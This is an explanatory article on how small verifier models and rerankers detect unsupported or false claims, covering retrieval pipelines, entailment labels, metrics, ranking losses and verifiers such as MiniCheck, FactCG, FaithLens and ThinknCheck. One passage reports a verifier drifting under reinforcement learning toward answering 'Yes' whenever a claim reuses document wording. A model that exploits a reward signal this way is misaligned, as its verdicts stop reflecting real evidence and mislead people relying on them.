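# Small verifier models and relevance rerankers as detectors of false and unsupported claims

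## Relevance, support and truth

A reranker is a model that reorders search results by their relevance to a query. A verifier is a model that scores whether a document supports a claim, which is a statement, usually one sentence long, that someone wants to check. Both work alongside large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which often produce fluent sentences that are false or have no basis in the documents supplied to them. Both can be small, meaning up to about 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so running them many times takes little compute. Whether a high score from either model indicates that a claim is true depends on what the model was trained to score and on the documents it receives.

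### The retrieval pipeline

Most rerankers and many verifiers work inside retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model, the generator, answers a question after receiving passages from a search system. *Fact or Facsimile?* (Wu, Zeng and Ding, 2025), a study of how much factual knowledge search models keep, describes the usual three modules: a retriever, an optional reranker and the generator.

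The retriever searches the whole collection, so it has to be fast. *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a design in which one encoder turns the query into a vector, another turns each document into a vector, and the system ranks documents by the inner product of the two vectors. The model never processes the query and document together, and *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) calls the resulting similarity "a coarse proxy for relevance". The reranker then processes the query together with each shortlisted passage, which takes more computation per pair but gives a better estimate of relevance. Only the top passages go on to the generator.

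*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-scale RAG pipeline from TREC, the long-running search evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two retrievers each fetched 1,000 passages per query, a fusion step merged the two lists, and a reranker sorted the top 1,000 candidates and kept 100. Participants who used this list had their generators write answers of at most 400 words, with citations for individual sentences.

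A verifier most naturally runs after the generator. It treats each sentence of the answer as a claim and scores it against a grounding document, the text meant to support it, such as a passage the answer cites or one the system retrieves afterwards. The check can also come earlier. *Self-RAG* (Asai, Wu and colleagues, 2023) mentions a system by Yoran and colleagues that uses an entailment model, a close relative of the verifier, to filter passages before the generator receives them. Corrective RAG, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, grades every retrieved document as correct, ambiguous or incorrect and falls back on a web search if none is graded correct. The Self-RAG system builds the checks into the generator, which learns to output one mark for whether a passage is relevant to the question and another for whether it supports the sentence just written.

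Fact-checking systems often have no generator, since someone else has made the claim. A retriever looks for evidence, and a verifier labels the claim based on that evidence. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) uses this two-part layout to compare systems.

Small models are appealing mostly because verifying an answer can take many checks. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small verifier of the same name, examines a set of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 separate facts, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography. If each check is a call to a large model, checking an answer can easily cost more than writing it. In the paper's price comparison, labelling about 13,000 claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with a verifier of 770 million parameters.

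### One claim and four passages

Suppose a user asks what the capital of Canada is, and the generator answers, "Toronto is the capital of Canada." The table gives three scorers' verdicts for each of four passages, assuming each scorer does its own job without error.

| Passage | Relevance to the question | Support for the claim | Truth of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ottawa is the capital of Canada." | High | Unsupported (contradiction) | False |
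| "Toronto holds a film festival every September." | Low | Unsupported (neutral) | False |
| "Toronto, the capital of Canada, lies on Lake Ontario." | High | Supported (entailment) | False |
| "Bread dough rises faster in a warm kitchen." | None | Unsupported (neutral) | False |

The relevance scorer gives the same high grade to two passages that contradict each other, as it should, since anyone trying to settle the question would want to see both. Fact-checking collections depend on this. *BEIR* (2021), a collection of search tests, uses the claim as the query and the passage that verifies it as the target. In *FEVER* (2018), a set of 185,445 claims checked against Wikipedia, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had annotators record evidence sentences for both supported and refuted claims. *DisastIR* (2025), a search benchmark for disaster management, has separate scales for relevance and entailment.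 A passage that directly refutes a claim would get the top relevance grade for fact-checking, which is reserved for direct support or refutation, but the lowest entailment grade, zero.

A finer relevance scale doesn't measure accuracy either. The TREC assessors graded passages from 0 to 4, and the upper grades depended on how many parts of the query a passage covered. A passage that covered four parts could therefore meet the wording for a 4 even if it was wrong about all of them.

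*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev et al., 2021) gives a test for support. A statement s is attributable to a passage P if an ordinary hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s". The sentence "According to the Lake Ontario passage, Toronto is the capital of Canada" is correct, so an ideal verifier should pass the claim about Toronto even though it is false.

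The test allows for inference. One passage in the paper gives George Harrison's date of birth (February 1943) and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music* (November 1968). It supports the claim that he was 25 when the album came out, although the reader has to work out his age from the two dates. The test also specifies a time of reading, because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" changes from false to true as the years pass. A passage does not support a claim merely by sharing its subject. *MedProbeBench* (2026), a benchmark of medical guideline writing, instructs its grading model to "judge evidential support, not topical overlap", which is necessary for texts like the film-festival passage.

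Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge factuality. They treat the source as a reference and leave its quality to other measures. *TRUE* (2022), which brought eleven consistency data sets into one format, also requires a text to be faithful to its grounding document, regardless of facts outside that document.

The truth column is "False" in every row because the passage doesn't affect whether the claim is true. To fill in that column, a scorer would need either factual information from outside the passages or a way to identify which passages are reliable. Support and truth can also differ when the claim is true. Given only the film-festival passage, an ideal verifier would reject the claim "Ottawa is the capital of Canada".

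So we can infer that a supported claim is true only if we assume that the document is right. Inferring that an unsupported claim is false requires a stronger assumption, that the document would have included the claim if it were true. This may be reasonable for a complete list of national capitals, but not for a paragraph about festivals. Wu and colleagues observe that most retrieval-augmented systems assume that retrieved text is relevant and reliable, which fails for the Lake Ontario passage.

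The problem is worse when the verifier has all four passages. *MiniCheck* counts a claim as supported if at least one document supports it, so it would accept the Toronto claim because of the one mistaken passage, even though the Ottawa passage contradicts it. The instructions in *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for checking long texts, would put the same claim under "not enough evidence", because some evidence supports it and some contradicts it.

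### Entailment labels

The words in brackets in the table come from textual entailment, also called natural language inference, an older language-processing task on which most verifiers build. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* gives the standard definition, which it credits to Dagan and colleagues: a text T entails a hypothesis H if, typically, a human reading T would infer that H is most likely true. T can entail H without H entailing T. The words "typically" and "most likely" make entailment looser than logical proof, and the definition lets the reader use ordinary background knowledge. The label is entailment if T entails H, contradiction if a reader of T would conclude that H is false, and neutral otherwise. Fact-checkers use much the same labels but call them supported, refuted and not enough information.

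The line between neutral and contradiction is not always clear. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian" next to a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer. The annotators had instructions to mark the claim as not having enough information, because a person can hold two citizenships, though many readers would call it refuted. Only something more explicit, such as a refused application for Canadian citizenship, would refute it. The Ottawa passage contradicts the Toronto claim only because "the capital" implies that there is just one. When five annotators labelled the same FEVER claims, they agreed fairly well but still disputed many cases, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.68, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

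The neutral label covers both passages that bear on a claim without settling it and passages that don't bear on it. *Beyond True or False* (2025), which analyses scientific and political claims aspect by aspect, uses four labels to separate the two, with "neutral" for the first kind and "irrelevant" for the second.

Many verifiers merge neutral and contradiction into a single label, "unsupported". *TRUE* does this for all its data sets because two labels are easier to standardise across tasks and match the practical job of filtering out unfaithful text. *MiniCheck* drops the contradiction label because contradictions are rare in its benchmark.

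Another reason to count neutral as a failure is that an entailment model can label an invented claim neutral rather than contradicted. *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026) tests a verifier on claims about video frames. One model captions the frame without seeing the claim, and an entailment model then compares the claim with the caption. Of the 11 invented claims the verifier caught, 7 were labelled neutral and 4 contradictions. If a claim mentions a car that isn't in the frame, the caption will describe what is there without saying that there is no car. The test covered only 40 decisions, but the same mechanism should hold for text, since few documents explicitly deny claims that someone might later invent.

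The merged label hides the difference between unproven and refuted claims. The Toronto claim is false if the Ottawa passage is right, but nothing follows about it from the film-festival passage, even if that passage is right too. A user who sees only "unsupported" cannot tell these cases apart, and some definitions of error depend on the difference. Under the instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), a detail absent from the reference answer differs from one that the reference contradicts, and correct additions are not hallucinations (the field's word for invented content). A verifier with a merged label would still flag those additions.

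Merging can also hide a weakness in the detector. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) tests a method that marks the faulty stretches of an answer. On question answering, the method found 87.6 percent of obvious additions with no basis in the source but only 14.0 percent of obvious conflicts with the source. Conflicts made up less than 8 percent of the faulty characters in that data, so missing most of them would barely lower a pooled score.

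The meaning of "supported" also varies. The film-festival passage supports only part of the claim "Toronto, the capital of Canada, holds a film festival." The TREC assessors had a middle grade, partial support, for such cases. *MiniCheck* requires support for every fact in a sentence, so the claim fails. The prompt in *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, counts a claim as supported if any part of it is, so the claim passes. Comparing results from different benchmarks requires knowing which of these rules each one used.

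### Measures

A verifier usually gives each claim a score, and the claim counts as supported if the score is above a threshold. *MiniCheck* fixes the threshold at 0.5 for every data set. Other work tunes it on labelled examples, which tends to overstate how well the verifier would do on a different kind of text. *TRUE* also reports a measure that needs no threshold, the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

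With a threshold in place, every verdict falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are supported claims that the verifier passes, and false negatives (FN) are supported claims that it rejects, in other words false alarms. True negatives (TN) are unsupported claims that it rejects. False positives (FP) are unsupported claims that it passes, and these are false acceptances, the error that matters most to anyone relying on a verifier to catch falsehood. (Some papers, *TRUE* among them, make the unsupported text the thing to detect, which swaps the names.)

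Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. It misleads when one label dominates. In the data sets that *TRUE* collects, the share of consistent texts runs from 10.2 percent in one to 81.6 percent in another. A useless verifier that passed everything would have an accuracy of 10.2 percent on one and 81.6 percent on the other. Balanced accuracy removes this effect by averaging the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported claims:

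Balanced accuracy = ½ × [ TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) ]

The verifier that passes everything now gets 50 percent on both data sets, the same as a coin toss. The measure gives the two labels equal weight even when one is rare, so it does not show how many flagged claims would be false alarms in real use.

Macro F1 is another way to handle imbalance, and it extends easily to three labels. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that actually belong to it, recall is the share of claims belonging to it that the verifier finds, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the labels' F1 scores. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a verifier that passes every claim has an accuracy of 90 percent but a macro F1 of 0.47, because its F1 is 0.95 for "supported" and 0 for "unsupported".

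Rerankers produce an ordered list, so the usual measures of their performance are based on the top of it. Precision at rank 1 is the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is correct. When each query has exactly one correct candidate, this equals the accuracy of the model's first choice, which Wu and colleagues call top-1 accuracy. Their test items pair an opening such as "The capital of Canada is" with one true continuation and three slightly altered false ones, so random guessing would score 25 percent.

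## How rerankers and verifiers are trained

A reranker and a verifier can be nearly the same network. Each takes two texts and returns a number, and developers often build both from the same general-purpose language models. What the number measures depends on the training examples, their labels and the loss, which is the quantity that training minimizes.

### Relevance labels and ranking losses

Many rerankers learn from MS MARCO, a collection that Microsoft built from real search queries. Annotators marked the passages that helped answer each query, often only one. *Improve Dense Passage Retrieval with Entailment Tuning* (Dai, Liu and Xiong, 2024) describes the usual format for training a retriever, in which each query comes with one relevant passage (the positive) and several irrelevant ones (the negatives). Reranker training uses the same format. Some negatives are random passages from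 the collection, while others are top results from an earlier search system, so they share the query's topic without answering it.

These labels don't record whether a passage is accurate. An annotator who relied on the passage "Toronto, the capital of Canada, lies on Lake Ontario" would have marked it as a positive for the question about Canada's capital. The passage that correctly names Ottawa could even be among the negatives if no annotator marked it.

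*Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives for Calibrated Ranking with Binary Relevance* (2022) divides ranking losses into pointwise, pairwise and listwise. In the formulas below, sᵢ is the model's score for passage i, yᵢ is 1 if the passage is relevant and 0 otherwise, and σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1.

Pointwise loss = −Σᵢ [ yᵢ ln σ(sᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − σ(sᵢ)) ]

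Pairwise loss = −Σ ln σ(sᵢ − sⱼ), summed over pairs in which i is relevant and j is not

Listwise loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ ln [ exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ) ]

The pointwise loss treats each passage as a separate yes-or-no problem. The pairwise loss falls as the relevant passage's score rises relative to an irrelevant passage's score. The listwise loss uses the softmax function to convert the scores for one query into shares that add up to 1, and it falls as the relevant passage's share grows. The contrastive loss that Dai and colleagues give for retrievers is this same softmax loss with a single relevant passage.

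*RD-Suite* (2023), a benchmark for training small ranking models to imitate larger ones, notes that the pairwise and listwise losses depend only on differences between scores. Adding a constant c to every score leaves the softmax unchanged, because it multiplies each exponential by exp(c), which cancels between numerator and denominator. *Improving Neural Ranking via Lossless Knowledge Distillation* (2021) calls this property translation invariance. The table shows an example with three passages, of which only the first is relevant, before and after adding 10 to each score.

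| | Scores 2, 1, 0 | Scores 12, 11, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax shares | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Listwise loss | 0.408 | 0.408 |
| Pairwise loss | 0.440 | 0.440 |
| σ of each score | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | all above 0.9999 |
| Pointwise loss | 2.13 | 21.0 |

The constant can also differ between queries, because the total loss is a sum over queries. Scores could cluster around 11 for one query and around 1 for another without increasing the loss. A threshold of 5 would then accept every passage for the first query and reject every passage for the second. So no particular score from a listwise or pairwise reranker indicates that none of the passages support the claim, or even that none are relevant.

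A reranker trained with a listwise or pairwise loss learns nothing from queries that have no relevant passage, where it should reject the whole list. All the labels for such a query are 0, so the listwise loss is 0 whatever the scores are, and the pairwise loss has no pairs to sum over.

In practice a single network scores all queries, so its scores are unlikely to shift between queries as much as the algebra allows. The loss doesn't set a threshold, but an engineer can fit one afterwards on labelled examples.

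Pointwise training puts scores on an absolute scale. *Regression Compatible Listwise Objectives* notes that the pointwise loss reaches its minimum when σ(s) equals the expected label for that query and passage. If a model is well trained, about 80 percent of the pairs it scores 0.8 are therefore labeled "relevant". Because the scale measures only relevance, the Toronto and Ottawa passages could both score 0.95.

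Developers often still prefer ranking losses to pointwise ones because they generally order candidates better. *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025) lists several methods that try to get the benefits of both by combining a ranking loss with pointwise calibration. One of them, calibrated softmax, adds a virtual candidate to every list. If its score stays at 0, adding 10 to all the real scores shrinks its share of the softmax from about 8 percent to almost nothing, so a constant added to the real scores no longer cancels out. In the comparison in *A Self-boosted Framework for Calibrated Ranking* (2024), this method ranked slightly better than two related ones but had the worst calibration of the three, and a plain sum of pointwise and listwise losses gave the best balance. Some of these systems predict clicks, so their calibrated scores estimate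 the probability of a click. None of these methods adds information about whether a passage is true.

### The verifier's loss

A verifier usually learns by cross-entropy, the same formula as the pointwise loss, with yᵢ now recording whether the document supports the claim. Many verifiers are language models that answer "Yes" or "No", and Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?*, turn the two probabilities into a score:

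Score = p(Yes) / [ p(Yes) + p(No) ]

Adding a constant to the model's raw outputs for both words would leave this score unchanged too. But the listwise loss divides shares among the passages, so one of them ranks highest even if none supports the claim. The verifier's score instead compares "Yes" with "No" for a single document, so an unsupportive document can score low whatever the other documents contain. A score above 0.5 means the model assigns a higher probability to support than to its absence.

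An experiment by Sanyal and colleagues suggests that the labels used to train a verifier matter more than the choice between a classification loss and a ranking loss. They trained Flan-T5-xxl, a language model of about 11 billion parameters (a little above the "small" range), on entailment labels in two ways. One version learned to classify each statement as supported or unsupported by a text. The other saw two statements about the same text and learned to rank the better-supported one higher. Average macro F1 over ten data sets was 0.77 for classification and 0.78 for ranking. Ranking did much better on one reading-comprehension set (0.83 against 0.66) and slightly worse on all three entailment sets. A ranking loss can therefore produce a decent verifier if the ranking is by support. The base model may have made this easier, since its "Yes" and "No" probabilities already gave it an absolute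 scale before the extra training.

### From entailment data to MiniCheck

Support labels first came from entailment data. ANLI (Adversarial NLI) has about 163,000 training examples, each pairing a short text with a hypothesis that an annotator wrote to mislead an entailment model. A model trained on such data can already check a claim against a paragraph, but Sanyal and colleagues note that the premises in the older and larger entailment collections are mostly single sentences. News articles and sets of search results are much longer, and the evidence for a claim can be scattered through them.

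SummaC (2022) applied entailment models to whole documents by scoring pairs of sentences and pooling the results. It uses only about 60 million parameters and 371,000 to 381,000 training examples, depending on the version. It is weak on claims that no single sentence supports, such as the claim about George Harrison's age if his birth date and the album's release date are in different sentences.

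AlignScore (2023) converted seven established language tasks into one format and trained a 355-million-parameter network on the resulting 4.7 million examples. This widened the range of training texts, though other researchers had designed the tasks for other purposes.

*MiniCheck* uses a small set of training examples made specifically for checking generated text. Its best model starts from Flan-T5-large, which has 770 million parameters, and trains on 35,000 examples. About 21,000 come from ANLI and were chosen because entailment models got them wrong while annotators were building that dataset. The other 14,000 are synthetic, about half from each of two procedures.

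### Claim to document

The claim-to-document procedure starts with a human-written claim, which GPT-3.5 splits into separate facts. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination, as with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date. GPT-4 then writes a document that paraphrases all of these sentences, with instructions not to state the conclusions that follow from them. The document therefore supports the claim, but a reader has to combine sentences to see that it does.

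To make an unsupported example, the procedure drops one sentence and has GPT-4 rewrite the document from the rest. Dropping the release date, for example, leaves a document about Harrison that no longer establishes his age when the album came out. Sometimes a fact is still supported because another sentence supplies the same information. GPT-4 therefore checks whether the remaining sentence, together with the claim's other facts, still supports the fact, and the procedure keeps the document only if the fact is unsupported. This check is easier than one against the full document because the text is so short.

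The last step reuses these documents with smaller claims. If the original claim contains facts A and B, the possible claims are A alone, B alone, and both together.

| Document | A alone | B alone | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences present | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| One of A's sentences missing | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| One of B's sentences missing | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

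Each of the lower rows can be filled in two ways, because either sentence of the pair can be removed. A claim with two facts therefore yields five documents and 15 examples, seven supported and eight unsupported, if all the documents pass the check. Every claim and every document with a missing sentence appears in both supported and unsupported examples.

### Document to claim

The document-to-claim procedure starts from real documents, because those written by GPT-4 don't look much like the ones a verifier will check in use. It splits each document into three chunks, and GPT-4 summarises each chunk in one sentence, which becomes a claim. The developers assume these summaries are accurate, reasoning that language models rarely make mistakes when summarising such short texts. They then split the claims into facts and recombine the facts as before.

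The procedure then deletes the sentences of the chunk one at a time. After each deletion, GPT-4 judges whether the shortened chunk still supports each fact, and the claim counts as unsupported if any fact is no longer supported. Many deletions don't change the result because the deleted sentence had no bearing on the claim. These cases keep the model from learning that shorter documents are less likely to support a claim.

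Finally, the procedure pairs each claim with the other two chunks of the same document. Journalists often repeat information, so a later chunk may well support part of a claim that came from an earlier one. If it doesn't, the pair is a difficult negative example, because the chunk covers the same people and events but lacks the required evidence. About 65 percent of the document-to-claim examples are unsupported, compared with 42 percent of the claim-to-document examples.

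GPT-4 supplies many of the labels. To check them, three of the developers labelled 40 examples from each procedure by hand and settled their disagreements by discussion. GPT-4's labels matched the agreed ones for 80 percent of the claim-to-document examples and 78 percent of the document-to-claim examples. Individual annotators' labels from before the discussion matched 85 and 88 percent on average, respectively. Roughly one training label in five is therefore disputable, and some examples have no clearly correct label. One claim was that a woman married in the village of Spean Bridge, but the document mentioned only that the couple lived there after the wedding.

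### What the paired examples teach

Suppose a verifier is trained on two documents that are identical except for one sentence, and only one of them supports the claim. If the verifier relies only on what the documents share, such as the topic, the names and most of the wording, it will give both the same probability of support, p. Its loss on the pair will then be −ln p − ln(1 − p), which can't go below 1.39, its value at p = 0.5. The verifier can lower the loss further only by using the sentence that differs.

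Relevance data rarely teaches a model to separate the Toronto and Ottawa passages. If the positive is about Canada's capital and the negative is about bread dough, a model that recognises topics can bring its loss close to zero. Difficult negatives help somewhat, because the model must distinguish a passage that answers the question from one that merely mentions Canada. But the Toronto and Ottawa passages both answer the question. The model would learn to separate them only if they had opposite relevance labels, and annotators following relevance guidelines have no reason to label them that way. The exception is a reranker trained on verification labels, which learns the verifier's task.

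Training results support the emphasis on data. The same Flan-T5-large network reached a balanced accuracy of 61.4 percent after training on all of ANLI and 74.7 percent after training on MiniCheck's much smaller mixture. Removing the synthetic examples from that mixture, which left 21,000 from ANLI, lowered accuracy to 59.9 percent. Part of that drop occurred because, without the synthetic examples, the model's scores were poorly matched to a threshold of 0.5. With a separate threshold fitted for each data set, the model trained without synthetic data reached 69.1 percent and the full model 75.1 percent. The synthetic examples therefore also improved how the model ranked claims.

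The synthetic negatives are also biased, because deleting a sentence removes information from a document without making the document contradict the claim. Most of the outright contradictions in MiniCheck's training data probably come from ANLI, and training on the merged label does little to make the model treat contradicted claims differently from claims not covered in the document.

### One supporting document is enough

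MiniCheck passes a claim c if its highest score against any document Dⱼ, maxⱼ M(Dⱼ, c), exceeds the threshold. This rule suits search results because most of them don't mention a given fact, so averaging over all of them would push the scores of well-supported claims below the threshold.

Accepting a claim when the verifier finds support in any one document leads to more false acceptances as documents are added. Suppose a verifier wrongly passes an unsupported claim 5 percent of the time when it sees one document. If its errors on different documents were independent, it would pass the claim 23 percent of the time with five documents and 40 percent with ten. Real errors are surely correlated, so the increase will be smaller, but extra documents can't make a false acceptance less likely.

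Checking documents one at a time can also reject a claim that they support together. If one document has Harrison's birth date and another has the album's release date, neither alone supports the claim about his age, so the claim is marked unsupported. *MiniCheck* assumes that a single document will be enough and suggests joining documents where it isn't, though none of the data sets in its benchmark required this. Long documents raise the same problem, since small models can process only a limited amount of text at once. Later verifiers such as FactCG split the documents into chunks of a few hundred words and again take the highest score.

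### Verifiers since MiniCheck

Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FactCG*, tested whether MiniCheck's synthetic claims were as complicated as real ones. They used GPT-4o to turn each document into a graph, in which every link is a relation between two people, places or things, and counted how many connected links, or hops, a claim drew on. They compared MiniCheck's data with RAGTruth, a collection of real answers and summaries from six language models. A single hop was enough for 71 percent of MiniCheck's document-to-claim examples, but for only 43 to 51 percent of RAGTruth's, depending on the task. Claims with four or more hops made up 1 percent of the synthetic data and 5 to 8 percent of the real data. The count covers only supported claims, since an invented claim may have no path through the document's graph.

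To fix this, Lei and colleagues built claims from the graph. They picked a chain of three or four links, had a language model write a claim that mentions everything on the chain, and then had it remove one of the relations from the document. The construction determines the label, so no model has to judge whether the claim is supported, though the label can be wrong if the language model fails to remove every trace of the relation. This produced 2,068 examples, half supported and half not. Another 14,646 came from question-answering collections whose questions need several pieces of evidence, with a language model rewriting each question and answer as a statement. They added all of these examples to MiniCheck's data.

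They also tested whether verifiers use the evidence they are supposed to use. From WiCE, a collection of Wikipedia claims with marked evidence, they selected supported claims that needed at least two sentences of evidence. They then removed sentences from the document so that no complete set of evidence remained. A verifier that relies on the evidence should pass the claim before the removal and reject it afterwards. The table shows how often this happened, first as a share of all claims and then as a share of the claims passed before the removal. Dividing the first share by the second gives the last column, the share of all claims that the verifier passed before the removal.

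| Verifier | Passed, then rejected (% of all claims) | Passed, then rejected (% of passes) | Passed with full evidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | 13.9 | 18.2 | 76 |
| MiniCheck, RoBERTa | 24.4 | 34.3 | 71 |
| FactCG, RoBERTa | 24.4 | 54.0 | 45 |
| MiniCheck, DeBERTa | 26.5 | 37.8 | 70 |
| FactCG, DeBERTa | 33.9 | 44.8 | 76 |
| MiniCheck, Flan-T5 | 28.9 | 37.0 | 78 |
| FactCG, Flan-T5 | 32.3 | 45.5 | 71 |

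AlignScore, which never trained on deletions, still accepted about four-fifths of the claims it had accepted with full evidence once the supporting evidence was removed. MiniCheck's figure was closer to two-thirds, so the paired examples do seem to help, but it still missed most removals despite training on thousands of missing sentences. FactCG's best-looking result is partly an artefact. Its RoBERTa version caught exactly as many removals as MiniCheck's, and these were a higher percentage of the claims it had first accepted only because it had rejected more than half of the supported claims. The DeBERTa version is a clearer improvement because it accepted more claims with full evidence and also caught more removals.

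Since MiniCheck, verifiers have also begun to write out their reasons. ClearCheck (2025) reasons before giving its verdict, and *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model of 8 billion parameters to give an explanation with its verdict. Si, Wang and colleagues started with FactCG's 52,000 examples and had DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for them. Filtering left 28,000 examples. An example was kept if the large model's verdict matched the existing label, the explanation made the correct label more probable for the small model, and showing the example to the small model as a demonstration helped it with at least half of a varied set of other examples.

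After ordinary training on these explanations, the model was trained with reinforcement learning. It wrote several responses to each example and shifted towards those with above-average rewards. Each response could earn one point for the correct verdict, one for the correct format, and one if its explanation led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct verdict. An explanation that just stated the right answer might also earn the third point, so that point is weak evidence of good reasoning. Removing the third point lowered average macro F1 for detection only slightly, from 86.4 to 85.7, while skipping reinforcement learning lowered the score to 82.6 and training without the filters lowered it to 81.2.

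These methods all edit the document, whereas Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) edit the claim in *InFi-Check*. They generate a claim that the document supports, then insert errors using nine kinds of edit. One replaces a name with another from the same document. Another turns a forecast into a fact, so that "The company forecast growth" becomes "The company grew", and a third shortens "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". Each original claim and its nine altered versions share one document, which again gives near-identical inputs with opposite labels. The resulting 15,660 examples train a verifier to quote its evidence, name the type of error, justify the verdict and correct the claim.

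Planted errors supply the contradictions that deletion doesn't, because a swapped name usually contradicts the document. They are also easy to make badly. When *MiniCheck*'s developers tried a simpler version, asking GPT-4 to inject errors into summaries, the resulting model did worse than chance on held-out claim-to-document examples. Those examples tested whether the model could combine sentences, which injected errors may never require, so the result is only weak evidence against Bai and colleagues' more careful procedure. In a sample of 100 examples from that procedure, expert annotators agreed that the planted errors were valid in 95 percent. But the procedure covers only the kinds of error its designers thought of, and a generator may make others.

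*ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) applies the reasoning approach to a model of only 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini wrote a chain of reasoning for each of 30,400 examples, and the developers discarded the examples where its verdict disagreed with the human label, about 21 percent, leaving 24,100. The trained model scored 78.1 percent, just above the 77.4 percent of a later, 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck. The comparison somewhat favors ThinknCheck, because its training examples came from the development portion of the benchmark used to compare them.

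Rao and colleagues attribute most of the success to reasoning, because an otherwise identical model that gave only a verdict scored 57.5 percent. That conclusion is hard to generalize, since MiniCheck's 355-million-parameter versions also give only a verdict, without written reasoning, and score above 72 percent on an earlier version of the benchmark. Rao and colleagues' verdict-only model also scored 21.7 percent on a set of scientific claims, where guessing would give 50, which suggests that its training or output had some problem besides the lack of reasoning.

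Reinforcement learning helped FaithLens but lowered this model's score from 78.1 to 74.2 percent when applied after training on the reasoning examples. The developers found in the outputs that the model had drifted towards outputting "Yes" whenever a claim reused phrases from the document. Rewarding correct verdicts reinforces reliance on word overlap as long as overlap usually predicts the label, and this reward had no term for the quality of the reasoning. The two experiments also differ in model size, data and length of training, so comparing them doesn't show which difference caused the opposite results.

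### Where relevance and entailment overlap

So far the two objectives look quite separate, but there is a reasonable case that they overlap. Dai and colleagues argue that, for question answering, a relevant passage is one from which the reader can infer the answer, and that this is a form of entailment. A question isn't a statement, so they first convert it into what they call an existence claim. "Who first stepped on the moon?" becomes "There exists a human who has stepped on the moon." If passage p entails answer a, and a entails existence claim c, then p entails c:

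(p → a) ∧ (a → c) → (p → c)

A passage must therefore entail the existence claim to answer the question, but entailing it isn't enough. A passage could establish that somebody has walked on the moon without naming anyone.

To test the idea, they ran an entailment model on passages and existence claims from three question-answering collections, including MS MARCO. The model gave clearly higher entailment probabilities to passages that contained the answer than to passages that didn't help. They then built this connection into a training method called entailment tuning. It joins a passage and a claim with the words "entails that", hides nearly all of the claim, and trains the retriever's encoder to reconstruct the claim from the passage. The encoder then goes through the usual contrastive training. Both retrieval and the answers that depended on it improved.

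This is good evidence that relevance and entailment go together in question answering. It is much weaker evidence about passages that contradict each other, because the entailed claim is only that an answer exists. For the question about Canada's capital, that claim is "There exists a city that is the capital of Canada." The Ottawa and Toronto passages both entail it, so both would get a high entailment probability and a high relevance score. The correlation would look excellent even though the Toronto passage is wrong.

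The overlap between relevance and entailment is weaker still when the query is itself a claim, as in fact-checking. Suppose a collection has 100 irrelevant passages and 100 relevant ones, of which 60 support the claim and 40 refute it. Sixty percent of the relevant passages entail the claim and none of the irrelevant ones do, yet a perfect relevance model would score the refuting passages as high as the supporting ones. Dai and colleagues recognise that relevance can work like this, giving the example of argument retrieval, where someone searching for "Dance Is Not a Sport" wants passages on both sides.

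Their other experiment tested retrievers directly by pairing each hypothesis with three kinds of premise: one that entailed it, a neutral one on the same topic, and one drawn at random. The retrievers separated entailing premises from random ones well but had trouble separating them from neutral ones. None of the premises contradicted the hypothesis, so the experiment doesn't show how a retriever would score one that did.

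## Controlled tests of relevance models on true and false text

The most direct test of whether relevance scores track truth is to have a model rank a true sentence against slightly altered, false copies of it. The copies share its topic and most of its words, so the model can't rank the true sentence first by topic alone. Wu and colleagues ran this test on retrievers and rerankers. Other researchers have used fact-checking evidence, planted fake articles and negated sentences, which test related but different abilities.

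### The FACTOR test

Wu and colleagues took their items from FACTOR, a benchmark that Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*. Each item uses one sentence from a real document as the true completion and all the text before it as the prefix. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, wrote false versions of that sentence by making small edits. In one item, a man named Donne finishes a term in the Cook Islands and becomes Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985. One false version changes the year to 1987, and in another he declines the post.

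An entailment model removed versions that didn't contradict the original, and a small language model removed clumsy ones. Each item has one true completion and three false ones, so random guessing scores 25 percent. Muhlgay and colleagues checked samples by hand and found that about 98 percent of the false completions were false. About one in eight of the false completions contradicted itself, so a careful reader could rule it out without knowing the facts.

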